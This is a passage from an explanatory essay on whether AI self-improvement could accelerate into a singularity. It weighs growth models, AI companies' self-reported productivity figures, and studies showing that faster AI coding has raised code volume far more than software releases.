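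In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other research lead to a singularity within six years, so a small amount of automation outside software can matter a great deal. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent a singularity if automation spreads to further tasks fast enough. The simulation assumes that AI can do all software research and doesn't predict when that will happen.

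Trammell and Korinek reviewed the economic literature on full automation and concluded that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all the work of making more machines, even if people still did all the research. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough to cause it on its own.

The financial loop already operates inside AI companies, whose revenue has roughly tripled each year. But investors supply most of the money these companies spend, so the strength of the loop depends on how much investors will pay for the next improvement. They could stop paying well before the technology reaches a limit.

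### Faster than exponential growth without a singularity

In the equation with *A*^*r*, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of formula. Suppose instead that

d*A*/d*t* = *A* × log(*A*)

One improvement could speed up the next if each AI researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they learn a little from one another. Kurzweil preferred this logarithmic formula because it avoids an actual infinity.

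If *A* starts at 2.7 and grows at a rate of *A* × log(*A*) per year, it reaches 15 after one year, 1,600 after two and about 500 million after three. It eventually overtakes every exponential, but it is finite at every date. A growth formula leads to a singularity if the times needed for each small gain, added up all the way to infinity, have a finite total. The total is infinite for *A* × log(*A*) but finite for *A*^1.001, so only the second formula leads to a singularity.

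No measurement over a limited range can tell these cases apart for certain. A laboratory might find that its returns parameter was above 1 as efficiency rose from 1 to 1,000, but this wouldn't show whether the parameter would still be above 1 at an efficiency of a million. Rising growth rates don't prove that a singularity is coming either. If an AI measure grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and its growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, the measure would still be finite at every future date.

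### The length of each round

These equations also treat feedback as continuous, but in practice it comes in rounds. Researchers have to design a new model, train it and put it to work before it can help them build its successor. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. Growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

Two hypothetical laboratories both start at level 1. The first adds 1 in each round, as in the earlier example, and its rounds keep halving in length, so it reaches infinity after two years. The second multiplies its level by ten every six months but never reaches infinity.

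At the end of the first year, though, the first laboratory is at level 2 and the second is at level 100. The first laboratory would reach level 51 at the end of its fiftieth round, but that round would have to last 56 billionths of a second. Light travels 17 metres in that time, not far enough to cross a large data centre. So knowing whether a curve has a singularity is little help in predicting how powerful the technology becomes before the curve describes something impossible.

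Real rounds of improvement vary in length. Ord estimates that developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology takes decades, and that improving a model's main training takes months. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the software that organises its work on a task, in seconds. But the fastest loops probably run out of improvements soon, because they leave the model itself unchanged.

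A limit on how quickly each improvement can be made would prevent efficiency from becoming infinite, but the acceleration could still be large. Suppose each round of improvement makes AI 50% more efficient, the first round takes a year, and each later round takes 10% less time than the one before. Without a limit, efficiency reaches infinity after ten years. If no round can take less than a month, the limit takes effect after a little over nine years, by which time efficiency has risen 17,000-fold. By the ten-year mark it has risen about 650,000-fold, and it then grows about 130-fold a year until something else stops it.

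This is roughly the course Ord considers plausible. Growth starts at the pace of human research, accelerates as AI shortens each round of improvement, settles at a much faster exponential rate and then levels off. Nobody knows how high it would go before leveling off. Physics might set the limit, or a much lower one might come from the available chips, the training data or weaknesses in the first AI system.

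### What the companies report

AI companies' own figures suggest AI is already speeding up their work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

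Cunningham and colleagues collect several other measures:

- Anthropic staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made them about four times as productive.
- In Anthropic's comparison of decisions about AI research, the same model did better than human researchers 64% of the time. For Claude models released in 2025 the figure was 50%.
- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding within the company had grown 100-fold in six months.
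- In a survey of technical workers by METR, the testing organisation, respondents estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

All of these figures are self-reported. The companies have a commercial interest in showing that their products are useful, and outsiders can't check most of the underlying data.

Some of the figures are also less dramatic than they sound. A share that grew 100-fold must have started at 1% or less, so OpenAI's figure could describe a rise from 0.1% to 10%. And if Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code and Claude writes at least 80% of it, the engineers write at most 1.6 times as much as before. Most of Claude's code adds to theirs rather than replacing it, but lines of code are a poor measure of discoveries. An engineer may halve the cost of training with ten lines, or merge thousands of lines for a tool that saves no time.

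### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold estimate to test for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up even if staff and computing power stop growing. Their test has three parts:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

They take the first part, the ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth, to be 1. For the third, they use Epoch AI data suggesting that doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, so each point would have to raise it by at least 15%.

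They estimate the actual figure from two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. If productivity has since risen fourfold, each point was worth about 9%. (The fourfold estimate was for a third model, Mythos Preview, so the comparison is only approximate.)

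The table applies the same calculation to the other reported gains. The last column gives the product of the three parts, which has to exceed 1.

| Reported measure | Gain | Gain per index point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR survey, low end | 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 |
| METR survey, high end | 2 times | 4% | 0.28 |
| Anthropic staff estimate | 4 times | 9% | 0.56 |
| Anthropic code per engineer | 8 times | 14% | 0.84 |

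Even the eightfold increase in code falls short of the gain needed, which was about twelvefold. These figures also overstate the effect, because they describe people's output, and people are only one part of research. If labour accounts for a third of research costs, a fourfold gain in its productivity raises total research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% for each index point.

There are two reasons not to find this too reassuring. The first is that 9% is an average over 16 points, and the effect has probably been growing. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last 8 points, each of those points raised productivity by about 19%, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the effect is increasing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

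Second, the threshold is itself uncertain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate, instead of threefold, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the same 9% would be enough. But research effort has also been growing faster lately, which would push the threshold back up. The calculation helps show which numbers matter, but we can't determine from present data whether the companies are above or below the threshold.

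A loop below the threshold still speeds up AI progress. With a strength of 0.56, one initial improvement leads to about 2.3 in total, counting the first. If staff, chips and the other outside inputs kept growing at the same rate, progress would eventually be more than twice as fast as without the loop, but it would stop accelerating. If those inputs stopped growing, progress would gradually slow down.

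### Looking for an acceleration in the results

One could skip these estimates and check whether AI is improving faster. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers an upward bend in benchmark results the clearest signal of this. He concludes that AI has made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly. He also looks at the price of computing power, which should rise if better algorithms raise the value of each chip faster than factories can produce new ones. The price may have begun to rise, though a rush of new customers would also raise it.

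*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model with a similar threshold at 1, but with a delay before each improvement affects research. In this model, rapid progress doesn't prove that there is a self-sustaining loop, because a company that triples its staff and chips every year can improve quickly without one. Slow progress doesn't rule one out either, because a loop just above the threshold may take a long time to become noticeable, especially if each round is long.

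Forecasters disagree about how likely a large acceleration is. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, while the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predictions) gave 8%. Both groups answered before most of the company figures above existed. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. His forecast is compatible with theirs because full automation does not guarantee acceleration. If *r* is below 1, AI systems' percentage growth rate will fall even if they do all the research.

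### What the loop would improve

AI will probably help much more with some parts of building a model than with others. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the computing power. If AI improves only one of them, training as a whole can never become more than twice as efficient. Some parts also have a limit on how much they can improve. A program that already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed can only get twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI learns to improve the next part.

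The loop could also work fully without making AI much better at tasks outside AI research. AI systems improve most easily at tasks where a computer can check the result, such as making a program run faster or proving a theorem, and these skills also help most with improving algorithms. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) observes that AI companies set out to build general intelligence but now concentrate on coding and AI research. He describes the belief that general superintelligence will follow soon after the automation of AI research as "almost the default story" of AI progress.

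Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Their condition for algorithmic progress to accelerate depends only on narrow capabilities. Broad capabilities could lag far behind, for example because there is too little good training data about nursing or management. They think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term, though a narrow system might discover a method that lets AI learn other skills quickly.

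Some narrow measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. An AI system that succeeds at 99% of tasks fails once in 100, and one that succeeds at 99.9% fails once in 1,000. At 100%, the number of tasks between failures is infinite, but the system has only become perfectly reliable at those tasks. Ord points out that METR's time horizon could likewise become infinite for a system that still lacked creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

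A forecaster who expects self-improving AI to lengthen lives therefore needs to estimate how much each improvement speeds up the next, and how much an AI system that gets better at improving algorithms also gets better at medicine.

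## How far faster tasks have led to larger results

Programming is the best place to see how much of a gain in one task reaches the final result, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record almost everything they do. A programmer saves a small batch of changes as a commit, then opens a pull request containing one or more commits to ask colleagues to check the changes and merge them into the product. The team periodically publishes a new version, called a release. So far AI has mostly sped up the first step, writing the code.

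### Amdahl's law

Suppose a new feature takes ten days of work, four to write the code and six to plan, review and test it. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the four days shrink to 0.4 and the whole job takes 6.4 days, so it goes 10 ÷ 6.4 = 1.56 times as fast. If the writing took no time at all, the job would still take six days, and the gain could never exceed 10 ÷ 6 = 1.67. In general,

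speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

where *p* is the share of time that a step takes and *s* is how many times faster it becomes. This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors help little with the parts of a program that have to run one after another. The journey in two equal legs followed the same formula.

The blogger Dubach (2026) applies the law to programming and estimates that writing code is roughly 25% to 35% of the work. With those shares, doubling the speed of writing code would make the whole job 14% to 21% faster. If writing code took no time, the job would be 33% to 54% faster.

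The law assumes that people spend the time they save on the remaining steps. Suppose ten people finish one feature a day, four writing code and six doing everything else. If writing code becomes ten times faster, they can finish 1.56 features a day, but only if most of the four move to planning, review and testing. If nobody moves, the six still get through one feature a day, and a growing amount of finished code waits for them.

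The law can also understate the gains, since AI may speed up the later steps too, or people may skip some of them.

### Single tasks

It isn't clear that AI speeds up even individual tasks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial by METR in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. This mismatch is a good reason to be wary of the productivity gains that staff at AI companies report for themselves.

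A follow-up with newer tools began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had taken part before, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase, and by 4% for the 47 newcomers, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on task time in either group.

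METR (2026) considers these data unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they would have to do half their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did join held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. The pay had also dropped from $150 an hour to $50, which made it harder to recruit people who were reluctant to work without AI.

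Giving everyone the same task avoids part of this problem. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to speed up a program for training AI models, and randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study covers only one task, and because it compares two AI models, it doesn't show how much either one helps compared with no AI.

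Even an accurate speed-up can overstate the benefit, because AI changes which tasks people choose. For this reason, METR (2026) asked technical workers in its survey how much more value they created with AI. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a data dashboard in an hour that would have taken her two days by hand. She was about sixteen times faster on that task, but if she would never have built the dashboard by hand, AI saved her no time. She spent an hour and got a dashboard that she had not thought worth two days.

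### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

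The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that increase may have had causes other than AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI. Their control group was colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and continued to rise with use. Their main estimate is that AI had multiplied output by 1.46 by April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods gave average gains from adoption of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero.

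There is little sign that engineers inflated the count of pull requests by splitting their work into smaller pieces, though this is easy to do. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain in pull requests. Nobody measured whether the additional code was useful.

Review was the harder problem, because the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The company coped mainly by handing reviews to AI, which reviewed about 19% of pull requests before the change and 84% after. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%.

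For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. Only the author had looked at about 11 of the first 100, compared with about 99 of the 310. Reviewers commented on about 65, up from 39. But if the company had insisted on comments for the same share of pull requests as before, reviewers could have handled only about two thirds more, not three times as many.

Review also got slower where people still did it thoroughly. Among pull requests with a written comment, the slowest tenth used to take at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of programmers, 78% of 239 respondents reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

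He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that engineers later had to undo. This is some evidence that the company could safely do with less human review. The finding doesn't cover outages, security flaws or code that becomes hard to maintain, and those problems can take years to appear.

### From code to users

The amount of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much more gets done. In *Who Is Using AI to Code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) examined more than 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. They estimate that AI writes 29% of the functions (small units of a program) in American Python code, and that this has raised code contributions by 3.6%. If people had still written as many functions themselves, the total number of functions would have risen by 41%, so most of the AI's functions probably replaced code that people would have written.

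The best evidence on later steps comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, before and after they adopted three kinds of AI tool. Autocomplete suggests code as a programmer types, a supervised agent edits files while the programmer watches, and an autonomous agent works alone and submits a pull request. The study compared each adopter with a similar developer from a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year may have been using AI privately.

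| Measure | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at almost every step, from seventeen times as many lines of code to 30% more releases. Some of the increase in commits may reflect timing, since programmers often adopt new tools when they start a busy project. Developers who adopted Docker, a popular tool without AI, made 23% more commits in the long run. The figure for releases is the least certain, because most developers published none in the weeks before they adopted AI and had to be left out.

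The last column adds the three effects. This may be wrong, because the people who adopted agents in 2025 may already have been using autocomplete, which would make its benefit part of their baseline. Multiplying the autocomplete gain by the combined gain from agents would give 3.3 times as many commits instead of 2.8, and 49 times as many lines instead of 17. Releases, which represent finished software, would hardly change, with a gain of 33% instead of 30%.

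To explain the shrinkage, Demirer and colleagues fitted a model to the autocomplete figures in which each step combines the previous step's output with human effort. The best fit has an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume between tasks in the whole economy. In this model, 228% more code leads to 9.1% more releases, and unlimited code would lead to only 9.5% more. The model is crude, with two parameters fitted to five data points, but it suggests that writing code even faster would add almost no releases. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, more than the model's 9.5% limit, probably because they also help with later steps such as preparing pull requests.

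Developers are releasing more apps, but total use of new apps has not risen. The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 in April 2026, yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. On Google's Android store, the number of new apps recovered from about 42,000 a month to 60,000, also without an increase in downloads. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people have no time to discover and try them.

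They also rule out that users are finding apps that suit them better, because the share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. This conclusion seems too strong. If 14% of 100,000 apps find a small audience, that is 14,000 apps, compared with 10,500 when 21% of 50,000 did. Some users may well have gained from the extra choice, even if they didn't spend more time on apps overall.

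Companies' internal records show a similar pattern. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, Harvard researchers Fiona Chen and James Stratton analysed data from more than 700 companies between 2021 and March 2026. After companies introduced AI agents, they produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests, but the number of planned tasks and features they completed did not change significantly. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average review time rose from 7.03 days to 10.48. If 23% more pull requests took an average of 49% longer to review, about 83% more would be under review at any one time.

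### Profits and national productivity

Evidence on profits is weaker. In *The State of AI in 2025*, a November 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 39% of respondents said that AI had affected their company's operating profit, even slightly. These answers are the respondents' own estimates. Profits are also a poor measure of output, because competition can force companies to pass their savings on to customers.

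Gains from faster programming could be hard to detect in national statistics. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so if 30% more releases made it worth 30% more, GDP would rise by 0.6%. Spread over three years, that is 0.2 percentage points a year, more than the 0.07 points of annual TFP growth Acemoglu first calculated for AI as a whole. But a gain of 0.2 points is about as large as the errors in the data. For example, a downward revision to the official count of jobs added in 2025 raised measured output per worker by about 0.25%.

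Brynjolfsson estimated in February 2026 that American productivity had risen by about 2.7% in 2025, roughly double the average annual growth of the previous decade, and attributed part of the increase to AI. One good year can't settle his disagreement with Slok, because productivity growth often changes by a percentage point or more from one year to the next.

### Reorganization takes years

Computers caused similar disappointment. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David replied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that electricity had gone through the same phase.

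Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but electric motors still drove less than 5% of the machinery in American factories around 1900, and they did not drive half of it until about 1920. Many owners at first used a large motor to turn the same shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned, which saved little. The bigger gains came from giving machines separate motors, which also let managers put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But owners of working steam-powered factories had little reason to scrap them. Manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s, and the economist Paul David calculated that electric motors could account for about half of the acceleration.

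At the software company that He and colleagues studied, developers who adopted AI opened 44% more pull requests in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. Old code may limit the gains from AI as David's old factories limited the gains from electric motors. If so, the gains should grow as companies replace that code.

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that a major new technology can make productivity look worse before it looks better. Suppose a company has 100 employees who make 100 units a year, and ten of them spend a year redesigning how the company works. Output falls to 90 and measured productivity drops by 10%, because statisticians don't count the redesign as output. The next year all 100 return to production and make 115 units. Measured productivity rises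 by 28%, which overstates the improvement because statisticians don't count the redesign as capital either. On a chart, the fall and rise look like a J. For computer hardware and software, they estimated that counting such hidden investment would have put American TFP 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017.

Both arguments are plausible for AI, but neither includes a deadline for gains to appear, so people could use them to explain away disappointing figures indefinitely. The J-curve can account for weak GDP figures, but it is a weaker explanation for low numbers of releases and downloads. These are counted directly, so hidden investment would lower them only if programmers were spending their time on redesign instead of new versions.

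### Telling a delay from a lasting bottleneck

The two most detailed studies support different explanations for why gains grow over time. He et al. found that a developer's output rises with accumulated use of AI, which is consistent with a delay while people learn and reorganize. Demirer et al. studied developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. Their gains fell and then levelled off for months, before rising sharply when Anthropic released a better model, Claude Opus 4.5. This suggests that the later increase came from better tools rather than practice. He et al. can't separate the two effects, because AI use at their company rose at the same time as the models improved.

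Researchers could separate them by comparing companies that have the same AI tools on the same date but adopted AI at different times.

| Measurement | Pattern if gains are delayed | Pattern if the bottleneck lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Releases at companies with the same tools | Companies that adopted early pull ahead | Early and late adopters end up level |
| Releases as coding gets even faster | Rise, and catch up with the growth in code | Barely move |
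| Time to review a change | Returns to normal with equally careful checks | Stays high, or falls only because people skip checks |
| New companies built around AI | Release far more per employee than older ones | Do only slightly better |
| Use of new software | Eventually rises with the number of releases | Stays flat |

The evidence in the second row so far favours a bottleneck. Commits rose 36% and releases 10% with autocomplete, while commits rose 109% and releases 20% with supervised agents, so releases rose less relative to commits with agents. But the study followed developers for only 30 weeks, and a release can take longer than that to prepare.

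Better AI could also remove the bottleneck by taking over review and testing, and releases would then rise even without reorganization. AI companies may be the first to show this. Anthropic's models now improve almost twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, according to a METR assessment reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If releases rose when a new model came out, and rose equally at companies with one year of experience and with three, the cause would be better tools. If companies that adopted agents in 2025 still release only about 30% more software in 2028, despite producing far more code, it will be hard to explain the gap as a delay.
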